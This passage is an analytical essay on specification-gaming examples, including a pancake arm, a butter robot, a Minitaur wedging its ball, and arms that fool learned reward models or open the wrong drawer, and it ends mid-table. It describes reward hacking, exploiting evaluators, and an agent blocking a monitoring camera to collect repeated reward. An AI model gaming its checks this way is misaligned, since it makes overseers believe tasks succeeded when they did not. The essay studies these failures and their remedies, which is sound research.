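Changing how much the learning algorithm values early rewards over late ones would not make throwing the better choice. Keeping the pancake in the pan earns reward in every frame that throwing it does, and continues to earn reward after a thrown pancake would have landed. Throwing could at best tie, if the session ended before the pancake landed.

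Throwing can still earn more reward than holding while the arm is bad at holding. If an attempt to hold the pancake lasts the full 20 seconds with probability p, and otherwise the pancake slides off at once, then trying to hold it earns more on average than a 10 m/s throw only when p is above about 9%. For a 5 m/s throw, the threshold is 4%. So the better the arm gets at throwing, the better it has to be at holding before switching earns more reward, and it gets little practice at holding while it throws.

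In this simulation, holding the pancake in the pan was probably harder than throwing it. Gravity pulled on the limbs, so the arm would have needed the right torque at every joint just to keep the pan level, whereas a throw needs little more than a strong jerk. The developer later increased the friction, which suggests the pancake had been slipping.

The table gives some support to the list's word "high". At any given speed, a pancake stays up longest when the arm throws it straight up, so an arm that was maximising air time would not throw for distance. The developer may have used "far" loosely, or the arm may have been able to throw faster sideways than upwards.

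Throwing the pancake far could have earned more reward for another reason. If the simulated floor had an edge, a pancake thrown past it would never have hit the floor, and the session would have run to its limit. That would have been a real exploit, but the developer mentions nothing like it, and the remark about total points is evidence against it.

### A poor solution or a hack?

Krakovna's rule for the list was that a behaviour should clearly be a hack and not just a poor solution. According to the developer, the throw was a poor solution even under the reward as written. The entry is still defensible, because the arm got as much reward for a pancake in the air as for one in the pan, and it exploited that. But most people who hear the story will wrongly assume that throwing was the best way to score.

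The developer then made the reward increase as the pancake got closer to the centre of the pan, while keeping the small reward per frame. The arm now held the pancake until the end of the session. Its movements were jerky but improved after some tuning of the physics.

This success doesn't show what had gone wrong. The new reward is lower than the old one while the pancake is in flight, which would remove a loophole. It also rises immediately with small improvements in steadiness, which would help an arm out of a local minimum. To test which explanation is right, someone could continue training the new arm on the old reward. If it kept holding the pancake, the original arm had merely been stuck in a local minimum, but if it went back to throwing, something in the old set-up must have made throwing worthwhile.

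The developer put code on GitHub, but the script named in the account belongs to a later version, in which the program rotates the limbs directly instead of applying torque. Anyone rerunning the first experiment would have to find the older code or rebuild the arm from the description. They would also have to choose the session length and training time. The account doesn't include the number of times the developer ran the training.

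### The butter robot on the same page

The list gives the title of the developer's page as "Pass the Butter // Pancake bot", but describes only the pancake. The other robot is a clearer case of specification gaming. It had to carry butter along a kitchen counter to a plate, steering around obstacles that it could detect only within a metre. The developer gives the final version of its reward in full:

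- +2 if the butter reaches the plate, which ends the session
- −2 if the robot falls to the floor, which also ends it
- −0.05 for every frame
- −0.15 for hitting an obstacle
- +0.075 times a measure of how close the robot is to the plate

At first, the developer set the reward for being close to the plate too high. The robot went as close to the plate as it could and stopped there, collecting points without ending the session.

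Unlike the throw, waiting could earn more than doing the task. Let w be the weight on closeness and c the closeness measure where the robot stops. Each frame of waiting earns wc − 0.05. If that is positive and the session is long enough, the total will pass the 2 points for delivering the butter. With w = 0.3 and c = 1, for example, 8 frames of waiting earn 2 points.

Even the final weight of 0.075 removes the incentive to wait only if c stays below two thirds. If c could reach 1, waiting would earn 0.025 per frame and match the reward for delivery after 80 frames. The developer reports that the final version worked quite well, so c was probably small or the sessions were short.

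A more reliable repair would be to reward progress towards the plate and penalize movement away from it by the same amount, since a robot that stands still makes no progress. The penalty is meant to prevent what the list reports from a 1998 paper, in which a simulated bicycle was rewarded for approaching a goal but not penalized for moving away, and learned to ride in circles around the goal.

The evidence for the butter robot, like that for the pancake robot, is only a few sentences long. But the butter robot's developer states the reward, describes the behaviour and explains why it was rewarded, and the arithmetic is consistent with that explanation. The butter robot is the best choice for a writer who wants one example from this page.

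### The creature that left the room

Jesús Higueras's video *Genetic Algorithm Physics Exploiting* (2015) is the only source for the list's "ceiling" entry. A genetic algorithm was meant to evolve a creature that would stick to the ceiling for as long as possible, and it scored creatures by their average height during the run. According to the list, the creature instead found a bug in the physics engine that let it "snap out of bounds". This entry is not one of the twelve robot cases, but it raises the same problem of evidence.

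Here the unwanted behaviour can score higher than the intended one. For example, in a 10-second run in a room with a 3-metre ceiling, a creature that climbs steadily for 2 seconds and clings to the ceiling for the other 8 would have an average height of 2.7 metres. One that lies on the floor for 9 seconds and then shoots up to 30 metres for the last second would average 3 metres without touching the ceiling. Capping the counted height at 3 metres would cut the second creature's average to 0.3 metres.

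The bug is also believable. Physics engines normally push objects apart when they overlap, and the push can be far too strong. The list has a similar case from a 2013 paper, in which evolved creatures sank into the floor between simulation steps and gained energy when the simulator pushed them out.

Higueras sent the case to the list himself, so the description probably comes from the person who ran the experiment, which makes it better evidence than a third-hand story. But the entry doesn't include the physics engine used, a description of the creature's body, or the number of generations the algorithm needed.

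The sliding walker also comes from a video, by the YouTube channel Code Bullet, but it is somewhat easier to check. The list gives its physics engine, Box2D, and links to a point about eight minutes into the video. It omits the reward, so a reader has to get that from the video.

### A spinning car that may not have been on the list

In another story, a simulated self-driving car rewarded for speed spun in circles. A tweet with a clip supposedly documents this. The April 2024 copy of the list has no such entry, but an earlier version may have had one, because entries do sometimes disappear. In November 2018, the blog post *How AI Agents Cheat* quoted the list as including an image classifier that treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of skin cancer, and that entry is also missing from the 2024 copy. The list is a usable source for the car story only if a version that includes it can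 be found.

The behaviour would not be surprising. Like a Roomba rewarded for its speed setting, a car in an empty car park could earn full reward by driving in circles, without ever having to brake for a bend.

A reward for speed does not always have this result, though. NVIDIA described a 2018 experiment in which the British company Wayve trained a real car on a private road. The reward was based only on speed, and each run ended when the safety driver took control. The car learned to drive. A car that circles on a road soon leaves its lane, so the driver takes over and the car loses the reward it could have earned in the rest of the run. If it earns 5 points per second and the driver intervenes after 2 seconds, it gets 10 points, compared with 300 for a minute of ordinary driving.

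A similar rule would have helped with the pancake. If the session had ended as soon as the pancake left the pan, the arm would have earned nothing for the pancake's time in the air. The developer would have had to remove the rule later, because the next goal was for the arm to toss the pancake onto a plate.

### Dead links

Krakovna's collection includes contest pages and YouTube videos, although Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed the System* (November 2018) introduced it as "a master list of scholarly references". These sources may disappear sooner than papers, because publishers and libraries try to keep papers available, while a company can close a website whenever it stops being useful.

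This happened to the pancake page, which was on Unity Connect, a site where Unity's users shared projects and looked for work. GameFromScratch's *Unity Closing Unity Connect* reported Unity's announcement that it would close the site on 4 February 2021. Unity told users to download anything they wanted from their profiles before it deleted their information. The April 2024 copy of the list still had the old link.

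The developer's text was on the other Unity site in May 2024. That copy opens with a note that the developer has added the butter robot, so the page has changed since it first appeared. The clip is hosted on a separate file server, so readers have to check its link separately. Anyone citing the case should use the surviving text and save a copy of both the text and the clip.

The ceiling entry is more fragile because its clip, original source and credit fields all link to the same video. If the uploader removes that video, only the list's own summary will be left, unless someone has kept a copy.

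### What a clip can and cannot show

Even when a clip survives, it can leave out much of what matters. Adafruit's *Robot learns how to flip pancakes* (2010) shared a video of a real seven-jointed robot arm learning to flip a pancake. According to the accompanying text, a person first guided the arm through the movement by hand, and reinforcement learning then refined it over 50 trials. Someone who saw only a successful flip would not know about the human demonstration or how many attempts came before.

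Game software also lets a person control a simulated arm directly, and a throw made with a keyboard could look just like a learned one. The developer's text makes this very unlikely for the pancake arm, but the clip alone could not rule it out.

The stage of training matters too. An arm that throws the pancake on its third attempt may be moving at random, but one that throws it on its ten-thousandth has almost certainly learned to. One creature flying out of a room could be an accident of the physics engine, but if its descendants did the same more and more often, that would be evidence that the score rewarded the bug. A video could show this by including several generations in order, with the score on screen.

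Clips do allow some measurements that a written summary does not. The flight-time formula also works in reverse:

u = gT/2 − h/T

A pancake that leaves the pan 1 metre up and lands 2.1 seconds later must have started upwards at about 10 metres per second. The list and the developer disagree about whether the arm threw the pancake high or far, and the same footage would show which it did. But the speed estimate depends on the playback speed and the simulation's gravity, both of which a developer can change. If the clip ran at half speed, the pancake would seem to take 4.2 seconds to land, and the calculated speed would roughly double.

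## The four-legged robot that wedged its ball

In the autumn of 2017, the machine-learning researcher David Ha tried to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk with a ball on its back. The ball slid into a hole in the robot's body, and the robot carried it that way. Ha described this in *Evolving Stable Strategies* (2017), a long post on his blog, beside an animation captioned "Learning to cheat". He also released code for the task, unlike, for example, the Roomba's owner.

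### Why the robot had a ball on its back

The robot is a Minitaur, a small machine from Ghost Robotics with eight motors driving its four legs. Ha used a model of it in PyBullet, a free physics simulator. The model is supposed to mimic the real robot, but a policy trained in a perfect simulation usually fails on real hardware.

Erwin Coumans, who wrote the simulated tasks that Ha used, had recently tried putting a duck on the Minitaur's back. If the duck fell off, the attempt failed. The hope was that having to keep its cargo in place would teach the robot a steadier walk, which would transfer better to a real robot. A robot that carries its ball in a hole doesn't need to walk steadily, so it missed the purpose of the task.

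Ha began with a Minitaur that had learned to walk without cargo, and it could carry the duck some of the time. The duck has a flat bottom and is fairly hard to dislodge, so he replaced it with a ball to make the task much harder.

### How an evolution strategy trains a robot

Ha's policies are small neural networks with two hidden layers. What such a network does depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. An evolution strategy looks for good weights by trying many variants, without calculating how each weight affects the score. Ha compared several of these algorithms, and the one that produced the wedged ball was CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It repeats four steps:

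1. The program draws a batch of variants at random around its current best guess for the weights.
2. Each variant controls the robot for one attempt, called an episode, and the program adds up the reward.
3. The program ranks the variants by their totals.
4. It shifts its guess towards the better variants and reshapes the random spread, so that the next batch varies more in the directions that paid off.

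The algorithm receives only one number per variant, so it can't distinguish a robot that walks 2 metres with a ball balanced on its back from one that walks 2 metres with the ball stuck in its side.

Ha often scored each variant on its average over 16 episodes instead of a single one, which prevents a weak policy from surviving through one lucky attempt. In a different task, where a two-legged robot walked on random terrain, averaging raised the final score from 220–230 points to over 300. He doesn't say whether he used averaging on the ball task, but he recommends it for most of the tasks in his software.

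If he did use averaging, it probably favoured the trick, because averaging rewards reliability and an exploit can be very reliable. Suppose one robot balances the ball for 4 metres half the time and otherwise drops it after half a metre, for an average of 2.25 metres. A robot that wedges the ball and crawls 2.5 metres every time would rank higher.

### The rule that a wedged ball satisfies

The post gives only the outline of the rule, which is that the robot fails if the cargo falls. Coumans (2017) published the details for his own version in *minitaur gym environment with bunny on its back* (the bunny is a duck in the program). Ha started from one of Coumans's examples but didn't say which. It was probably this one, since Coumans posted it on 29 October 2017, the day Ha created his code repository.

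With the default settings, the total reward for an episode is

reward = x − 0.005 × E

where x is how far forward the robot has moved, in metres, and E is a measure of the energy its motors have used. The episode ends early in either of two cases:

- The cargo touches the ground.
- The robot falls, which the program takes to mean that its body tilts by more than about 32 degrees or drops below a height of 13 centimetres.

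Otherwise the robot can keep walking for 1,000 steps, or 10 simulated seconds.

The first condition is the program's only check on the cargo, and it tests only for contact with the floor. The designers wanted the ball to stay on the robot's back, but a ball wedged in a hole in the robot's body is also off the floor, so the episode continues and every metre counts in full.

Coumans's program can also penalize vertical shaking and sideways drift, but both penalties are zero by default. That leaves only the energy penalty, the danger of falling over and the risk of losing the cargo to discourage a rough walk, and having the ball in a hole removes most of the risk of losing it.

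Whether wedging the ball scores best depends on how well the robot can balance it. If a balancing robot keeps the ball up for a fraction f of the episode, then, ignoring the energy cost, a robot with a wedged ball goes further when its speed is more than f times the balancing robot's speed. At half the speed, for example, it goes further if the balancing robot drops the ball before the halfway point of the episode. If the balancing robot never drops the ball, the faster robot goes further. The reward doesn't depend on where the robot carries the ball, which makes this a clearer case of gaming than the pancake throw, where the reward was higher for what the developer wanted.

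These details come from the duck version. Ha's ball task is defined in a separate file in his repository, and he may have changed some of the rules there.

### Did the robot learn to wedge the ball?

In Coumans's version, the policy receives 28 numbers: the angle, velocity and torque of each of the eight motors, and four numbers for the orientation of the body. None of them describes anything the robot carries. If Ha kept these inputs, his robot could have detected the ball only indirectly, through small changes in its tilt or in the load on its motors.

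That makes balancing a ball extremely hard. A person carrying a marble on a tray watches the marble and tilts the tray to counter its movement, which this robot could not do. It also raises the possibility that the robot had learned only to walk, and that the ball rolled into the hole during the first few steps, as it would have with almost any gait.

Ha, by contrast, writes that the policy carried the ball by "first having the ball slide into a hole made for its legs", which suggests that getting it there was part of the solution. The training method gives this reading some support, because variants that shook the ball onto the floor would have scored poorly and been eliminated. A policy can also learn to lean to one side early on without sensing the ball.

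Ha could have helped to settle this by putting the same ball on the robot's back while it ran a policy that had learned to walk without cargo. If the ball had ended up in the hole just as often, training with the ball would have taught the robot little or nothing about using the hole. He reports trying that policy with the duck but not with the ball.

Either way, the rule was at fault because it gave full credit to a robot that had stopped balancing anything. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a paper on simulated walking tasks, examines the rule for ending an episode and the choice of what the robot senses, and counts both among the design decisions that strongly affect results. In the duck version, both would have worked against balancing.

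Unlike the sliding walker's trick, this one doesn't seem to rely on an error in the simulated physics, since a real ball can lodge in a gap. It might well work on the actual Minitaur if that robot has the same opening.

### The smaller ball

Ha fixed the problem by making the ball smaller. CMA-ES then found a policy that walked while balancing the ball, and the same policy could also carry the duck. He hoped this kind of training would be useful for real robots, but he didn't report testing it on one.

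It isn't obvious why a smaller ball should help, since one might expect it to fit into the hole more easily. Ha doesn't explain. One possibility is that the hole is open underneath. A ball of radius r resting on a slot of width w sinks into it by

r − √(r² − w²/4)

as long as the ball is wider than the slot. With invented sizes, a ball 12 centimetres across would sink 2.7 centimetres into a 10-centimetre slot and stay there. A ball 9 centimetres across would fall through and hit the floor, which ends the episode. The hole would have turned from a shelter into a hazard.

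The physics of rolling fits this explanation. A solid ball rolls down a slope with the same acceleration whatever its size, so shrinking the ball should not have made it much easier to balance. The change more likely worked because the robot could no longer wedge the ball.

But the type of policy may have changed too. The successful policy was stochastic, meaning that some of its weights took new random values each time it acted. Ha notes that such noise can help a learner escape from a local optimum, which is what the pancake arm's developer suspected in that case. He doesn't say whether the policy that wedged the ball was also stochastic. If it wasn't, the noise may partly explain the later success. Someone would have to train both kinds of policy with both sizes of ball to find out.

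If the robot in the second animation still could not sense the ball, it is a little surprising that it could balance one. The smaller ball may have been resting against a ridge or dip in the robot's back.

As far as the post shows, the repair did not change the rule. A ball that came to rest somewhere else off the floor would still have counted as carried. Ending the episode when the ball drops below the robot's back would be safer. Other programmers have since built a set of cargo-carrying tasks, including a Minitaur with a sphere, that apply a penalty when the cargo falls below a certain height.

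Ha could also have put the duck on the robot that wedged its ball. If that robot had carried the duck as well as the later one did, the exploit would have done very little harm, because the robot would have learned a fairly steady walk anyway. If it had thrown the duck off, that would have shown directly how far the trick defeated the purpose of the task.

### What Ha released

Ha writes that the ball task is included in ESTool, his public software. This is unusually good support for a claim in a blog post, since anyone can read the rule the robot exploited. But the released task may not be the version in which the robot exploited it, because Ha shrank the ball afterwards and a released task would normally have the size that worked. The post doesn't give either size. If someone trained a robot on the released task and it balanced the ball properly, that wouldn't contradict Ha's account. The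 earlier size may still be in the repository's history, if he saved it there.

The instructions reproduced by Ecosyste.ms include a command for replaying a robot that Ha had trained to carry the duck, but no such command for the ball. The weights of the policy that wedged the ball would be the best evidence, because a reader could run that policy a hundred times, count how often the ball ended up in the hole, and look at it from any angle.

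The code is also old. Ha last tested it with PyBullet 1.6.3 and version 0.9.4 of Gym, OpenAI's toolkit, and he warns that it breaks from Gym 0.10.0 onwards. The repository was last changed in December 2022, and SourcePulse's *estool by hardmaru*, an automated summary of the project, rates its maintenance as inactive. The code should still run with those old versions, but it would probably need some rewriting to work with current ones.

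Training takes a fair amount of computing. With Ha's recommended settings for a large machine, each round tests 256 variants in 16 episodes each. At 10 seconds per episode, that is up to 11 hours of simulated walking per round. A simulator can run much faster than real time, though, and spread the work over many processors. Ha trained another four-legged robot within hours, also using 256 variants per round. Ten runs of the ball task should therefore be feasible for a hobbyist with time and access to a large machine.

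No one seems to have published such a rerun, which would mainly add a count of how often training produces the cheat. Ha gives figures for other experiments in the same post, including an unflattering one for a robot arm that grasped its object only 70 to 75% of the time, but he gives none for the ball. He writes that the change "didn't immediately result in a stable balancing policy" and that CMA-ES found "a policy" that cheated. This could describe one training run or several, and the animation doesn't show which.

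### How the list tells it

According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the robot "discovers that it can drop the ball into a leg joint" and can then "wiggle" along with no danger of losing it. This differs from Ha's account mostly in small ways.

Ha wrote that the ball slid into a hole made for the legs, whereas the list says it went into a leg joint. A ball jammed in a joint might stop the leg from bending, while a ball in a hole in the body could leave the legs free. The word "wiggle" isn't in the post either, and probably comes from someone who watched the animation. "Discovers" describes the search algorithm better than the robot, particularly if the robot could not sense the ball. The list also omits the smaller ball, so its readers don't learn that the robot went on to do what Ha wanted.

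The list links to the animation through RawGit, a free file-hosting service whose owner announced in 2018 that it would close. The file is in one of Ha's repositories, and he now links to other animations there through a different service, so the clip should remain available even if the list's link stops working.

The list gives the author as "Otoro, 2017", but Otoro is part of the blog's web address. The same person is listed as "Ha, 2018" in another entry, about a simulated walker that gave itself very long legs. A reader who counted authors in the list would mistake them for two independent sources.

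## The robot arm that fooled its goal classifier

Ha's Minitaur met a condition that a programmer had written, but in the list's "Goal classifiers" entry, a neural network judged from images whether a robot arm had finished its task. The arm learned to fool the network. OpenAI's simulated hand had misled human raters who watched it through a camera, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats a machine evaluator as the harder version of that problem.

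The original source is a post by Avi Singh on the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR) blog, dated 28 May 2019. *Specification Gaming Examples* quotes the caption of the post's animation. The arm was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. The classifier gave a success probability of 1.0, but the arm had not solved the task. According to the caption, the learning algorithm had exploited the classifier "by moving the robot arm in a peculiar way", because the classifier's training had not included negative examples of that kind.

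The entry repeats Singh's own words, so the account hasn't changed in the retelling. The caption also states the reward and suggests a cause, which is more than OpenAI's three sentences about the hand do. It doesn't say how many training runs there were or how many ended this way.

### How a classifier becomes a reward

The method lets someone specify a task with pictures instead of a formula:

1. A person collects goal images, which show the finished task.
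2. The arm moves at random for a while, and the images from this period serve as negatives.
3. A network trains on both sets until it can tell them apart. For any image, it outputs a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the image shows a finished task.
4. Reinforcement learning uses that output as the reward, so the policy changes in whatever way raises it.

The fourth step undermines the third because the classifier learned to tell finished tasks from random movement, but a policy in training soon stops moving at random.

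A formula shows what goes wrong. Let G(x) be how common an image x is among the goal images, and N(x) how common it is among the negatives. If the two sets are the same size, the best possible classifier outputs

G(x) / (G(x) + N(x))

For an image of the object on the marker, N is close to zero and the output is close to 1. For an image of random flailing, G is close to zero and so is the output. A peculiar pose that appears in neither set gives 0/0, so the training data don't determine the output and the network extrapolates. An arm with several joints can take a huge number of poses, some of which will score highly by accident, and training pushes the policy towards those poses.

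Once the output reaches 1.0, the arm has nothing more to gain by pushing the object. (The true figure was probably something like 0.9996, rounded for display, but a gap that small would hardly affect training.)

The caption does not specify what the classifier responded to in the picture. If the goal images all showed the arm beside the marker, the network may have learned to rely on the arm's position instead of the object's. The arm may also have hidden the object or the marker from the camera. Someone with the policy and a simulator could test this by freezing the arm in its odd pose and moving the object around where the camera could see it. If the output stayed near 1.0 wherever the object was, the network was ignoring the object.

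### A simulated arm or a physical one?

The research behind the post is in Singh and colleagues (2019), *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*. They describe how a policy can exploit a goal classifier, but they don't illustrate it or measure how often a classifier gives false positives. The animation and the figure of 1.0 come only from the post, so the post is the source to cite for the incident and the paper for the remedies.

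The caption mentions only "the robot". The animation's file name, pr2_classifier.gif, suggests a PR2, a two-armed research robot. Researchers have used both real and simulated PR2s, so the file name doesn't establish which kind this was.

An earlier paper, *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018), provides a better clue. In it, Fu, Singh and colleagues trained a simulated seven-joint arm to push a cylinder to a goal, using small camera images and a classifier as the reward. The classifier they built in the ordinary way failed on this task. The experiment closely matches the animation, so the arm in the animation is probably simulated and may come from this experiment or a successor. This is an inference, but it is reason enough not to cite the case as a failure on physical hardware.

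Fu and colleagues compared the ordinary classifier with an improved one and with an exact success signal, which gave a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table shows each system's average final distance from the goal over five trials, in the version of their method that rewards the policy at every step.

| Task | What the policy senses | Ordinary classifier | Improved classifier | Exact signal |
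|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a point through a maze | Images | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walk a four-legged "ant" to a spot | Joint angles and coordinates | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Push a cylinder to a goal | Images, joint angles and velocities | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The classifier for the pushing task had 10,000 examples of success, so it had plenty of goal images. The problem isn't limited to classifiers that use camera images, because the ant also failed, and its classifier received coordinates.

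These distances still don't prove exploitation. The cylinder could end up far from its goal because the policy found a pose that the classifier overrated, or because the classifier gave low scores almost everywhere and so provided no guidance. The classifier's output at the end of each run would distinguish the two, but the table of results doesn't include it. Only the post's animation shows a high score on an unfinished task.

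### Supplying the missing negatives

VICE, Fu and colleagues' improved method, keeps retraining the classifier with the policy's own recent behaviour as negatives. If the policy spends half its time in a peculiar pose, then N is 0.5 for that pose while G is still 0, so the classifier's output falls to 0. The pose is no longer rewarded, and the policy has to try something else. It may find another pose that the classifier overrates, but the next round of retraining will lower the output for that pose too.

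Once a policy starts to succeed, its successes will be labelled as failures, but the formula suggests that the damage is limited. In the simplest case, all goal images look alike, so G is 1 for a finished task. The output for a finished task is then 1/1.5, or 0.67, if the policy finishes half the time, and 0.5 if it always finishes. The reward for success has then halved, but the reward for anything else is still close to zero.

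Real goal images vary, though. A success that looks unlike any of the goal images appears only among the negatives, so the classifier learns to reject it.

Singh and colleagues therefore added a person to the training process. The software selects images that the classifier rates as likely successes and asks the person whether the task is finished. This is an efficient way to look for exploits, because a policy that exploits the classifier produces images that get high ratings. If the person answers no, the image becomes a negative example that the classifier lacked. If the person answers yes, the image is labeled a success, whereas VICE alone would have counted it as a failure. The method depends on the person being able to tell from the image whether the task is finished.

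They tested the approach on three physical tasks: arranging objects, placing books and draping cloth. People answered between 25 and 75 queries, covering a tiny fraction of the robot's images, and the robot practiced for one to four hours. With the ordinary classifier, its success rate was 0% on all three tasks. It learned all three when the classifier was trained with the human answers and with the policy's own images as negative examples.

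That is strong evidence that the remedies work, but weaker evidence about how often policies exploit an ordinary classifier, because a policy that learned nothing could also have a success rate of 0%.

The missing number would be fairly easy to obtain. The paper's public code can train a policy with the ordinary classifier, with either remedy alone, or with both, and it lets the user set the number of runs. In a simulated task, the program has access to the object's position, so an experimenter could count the attempts in which the classifier's output exceeds 0.9 while the object is nowhere near its target.

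### Judges for any task

Each of Singh's classifiers recognised when one particular task was finished. More recent reward models are supposed to judge any task from a video and an instruction in words. Most are built on vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) compared 22 models on videos of robots and concluded that general-purpose vision-language models were not yet reliable rewards in every setting. They also trained two models of their own, which came first and fourth. When they used the larger one to train physical robots, the robots did better than those trained with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but rewards from a human still worked best.

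Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), a competing group, then counted RoboReward's mistakes during training. In *Robometer*, they trained a physical arm to handle a particular bowl on a cluttered table, and the reward model decided when each attempt had succeeded.

| Reward model | Correct reports of success | False reports of success | Success rate before training | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
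| RoboReward | 6 | 45 | 20% | 55% |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 20% | 85% |

88% of RoboReward's success reports were false. It often gave the top score when the arm had picked up a different object, and each false report ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake. In a harder task that began with putting corn in a pot, RoboReward often counted corn that had landed near the pot as being in it. The policy trained on its scores dropped corn into various parts of the dish rack. Its success rate stayed at 20%, while the policy trained with Robometer reached 70%.

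The 88% is a rate of false success measured on a real robot, which the 2019 post and paper lack. But it isn't the rate at which the arm learned to cheat in training, because the starting policy already tended to move the wrong object, and the count doesn't separate that behavior from what training added. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials. Liang and colleagues were also testing a rival's model against their own, which had no false reports.

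### The arm that opened the wrong drawer

Robometer's clean record ended in October 2026, when Luo, Xu and colleagues used the reward model to train a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of several (*CriticHack*, 2026). They counted an attempt as a wrong-drawer failure if the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 2 centimetres further open and did not complete the task. The simulator recorded the position of every drawer, but Robometer never received this data.

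They ran each kind of training several times and tested the resulting policies on 512 fixed starting positions. As a control, they trained policies on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. They then ran some of the policies on a physical Franka arm, with 120 trials per reward.

| Training reward | Simulation: right drawer | Simulation: wrong drawer | Physical arm: right drawer | Physical arm: wrong drawer |
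|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| RoboReward | 23% | 26% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Simulator's record | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |

Training on Robometer made the arm better at its task and much more likely to open the wrong drawer. On the physical arm, the wrong drawer became the more common result, with 29 trials against 21. The control rules out the possibility that any training would have done this. On hardware, the gap between Robometer and the control is very unlikely to be zero, but it could be anywhere from about 4 to 25 percentage points.

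Someone who tracked only the success rate would have been satisfied with this training run, and the usual test of a reward model's accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. For the starting policy, a randomly chosen success had an 85% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen failure. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the chance was only 54%, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure hid this weakness because the arm achieved very little in most failures, and Robometer easily distinguished those from successes.

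According to the 2019 caption, the classifier failed because it had never trained on a certain kind of negative example. Luo and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis for Robometer. Its training did include videos paired with the wrong instruction, but when they changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still rated attempts that opened the middle one higher. It could recognise that a drawer was being opened, but not which drawer the instruction meant. Luo and colleagues recommend training on negatives in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

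### Why a near miss can outgrow the average failure

Wrong-drawer failures became more common even though successes scored slightly higher, because both replaced worse attempts.

Luo and colleagues start from a standard result about training that maximises reward while staying close to the starting policy. In the ideal case, training multiplies each outcome's frequency by exp(r/β), where r is the outcome's reward and β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting point. It then rescales the frequencies so that they add to 100%. When training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average reward of everything it can replace.

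In their drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. The rough estimate below treats each outcome as if it always received its average, and sets 1/β to 2.

| Outcome | Average reward | Share before | Multiplier | Estimated share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 0.64 | 17% | 3.6 | 30% |
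| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 3.4 | 23% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 1.4 | 47% |

The measured shares were 27% for the right drawer and 25% for the wrong one. Even this crude version comes close, although 1/β was chosen to give a realistic amount of change.

The same reasoning can predict problems before training starts. Luo and colleagues tested this on a task in which the arm had to stack a red cube and leave a decoy alone. Robometer, the reward model, tended to score whichever cube came from one of the two starting positions higher. With a decoy of nearly the same red in that position, they predicted that training would favour the decoy, and the share of attempts that stacked it rose from 20% to 69%. When they swapped the two cubes, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero and the success rate reached 88%, so testing only this second layout would have made the reward model look excellent.

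This differs from the BAIR case because the starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts, and training made this error more frequent. The peculiar pose was probably rare or absent before training, since otherwise the random movements would have included it among the classifier's negative examples. Checking the starting policy's behaviour can catch mistakes it already makes, but can easily miss a pose that appears only during training.

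### Changing the picture instead of the judge

VICE and the human queries both repair the classifier, whereas Luo and colleagues left Robometer unchanged and altered the images it received. After each simulated attempt, they copied the scene, moved every object not named in the instruction back to its original position, and rendered the images again. A wrongly opened upper drawer therefore appeared untouched, and the average score for a wrong-drawer failure fell from 0.61 to 0.19.

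Policies trained on these edited images opened the correct drawer in 31% of simulated attempts and the wrong one in 16%, matching policies trained on the simulator's own record. On the physical arm, they opened the wrong drawer in 11% of attempts, compared with 24% for ordinary Robometer training. Re-rendering the images without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from moving things back.

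The edit needs a simulator during training, though the finished policy can then run on a real robot. It also wouldn't have helped the BAIR arm directly, because that arm exploited its own pose rather than a stray object. The closest equivalent, which would also work on a physical robot, would be to return the arm to a standard resting pose before taking the picture that the classifier scores. The goal images would have to show the same pose, and the score would then depend on little except the object and the marker.

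### How much testing there has been

These experiments are unusual. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed roughly 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour. It called robotics research on how far a policy can be optimised against a learned judge "largely undeveloped". Its search ended in early July 2026, before Luo and colleagues' paper appeared.

They also explain why a classifier that is accurate enough for other purposes can fail as a reward. When it sorts existing videos, its occasional errors tend to average out. But training searches for the inputs that score highest, so a single rare type of image with a wrongly high score, such as the peculiar pose, can be enough to ruin the result.

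Wan and colleagues propose scoring each trained policy again with a panel of judges that were not used in its training. A policy that has only learned to get high scores from one judge should score poorly with the others. This would probably have exposed the BAIR arm, since separately trained classifiers are unlikely to overrate exactly the same pose. But a panel helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes, so it might not have exposed the wrong-drawer failures. RoboReward gave those failures and successes the same average score, 0.95, so adding it to a panel would have done little to correct Robometer.

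### Blocking the camera

None of these measurements on robots involves occlusion, the trick attributed to OpenAI's simulated hand. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which describes a model that predicts rewards from images, acknowledges that the model's predictions get worse when something blocks the view. The model uses more than one camera view, including one from the gripper, and can estimate its confidence in each reward. A training program could use that estimate to withhold reward when the view is poor. But this would help only if the estimate stayed low for the strange images that a policy learns to produce. A confident error like the 1.0 in Singh's animation would still be rewarded.

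*MONA* (2025) contains the closest recent experiment with a blocked camera, though it uses a small grid of squares instead of a robot. An agent earns 1 point for each block it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block entering the hole. If the agent parks a block in the camera's line of sight, the episode continues and the agent can collect the reward more than once. An extra point offsets the penalty for 100 steps, so the agent gains much more from blocking the camera than it loses in extra steps. The agent exploits a stopping rule that depends on a clear view, whereas the BAIR arm needed an image that its classifier misjudged.

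## What a single unrepeated report can support

Luo and colleagues could measure how often their robot arm opened the wrong drawer, but most of the informal cases consist of one report of one incident. Writers still use these cases to support four different claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What one unrepeated report adds |
|---|---|---|
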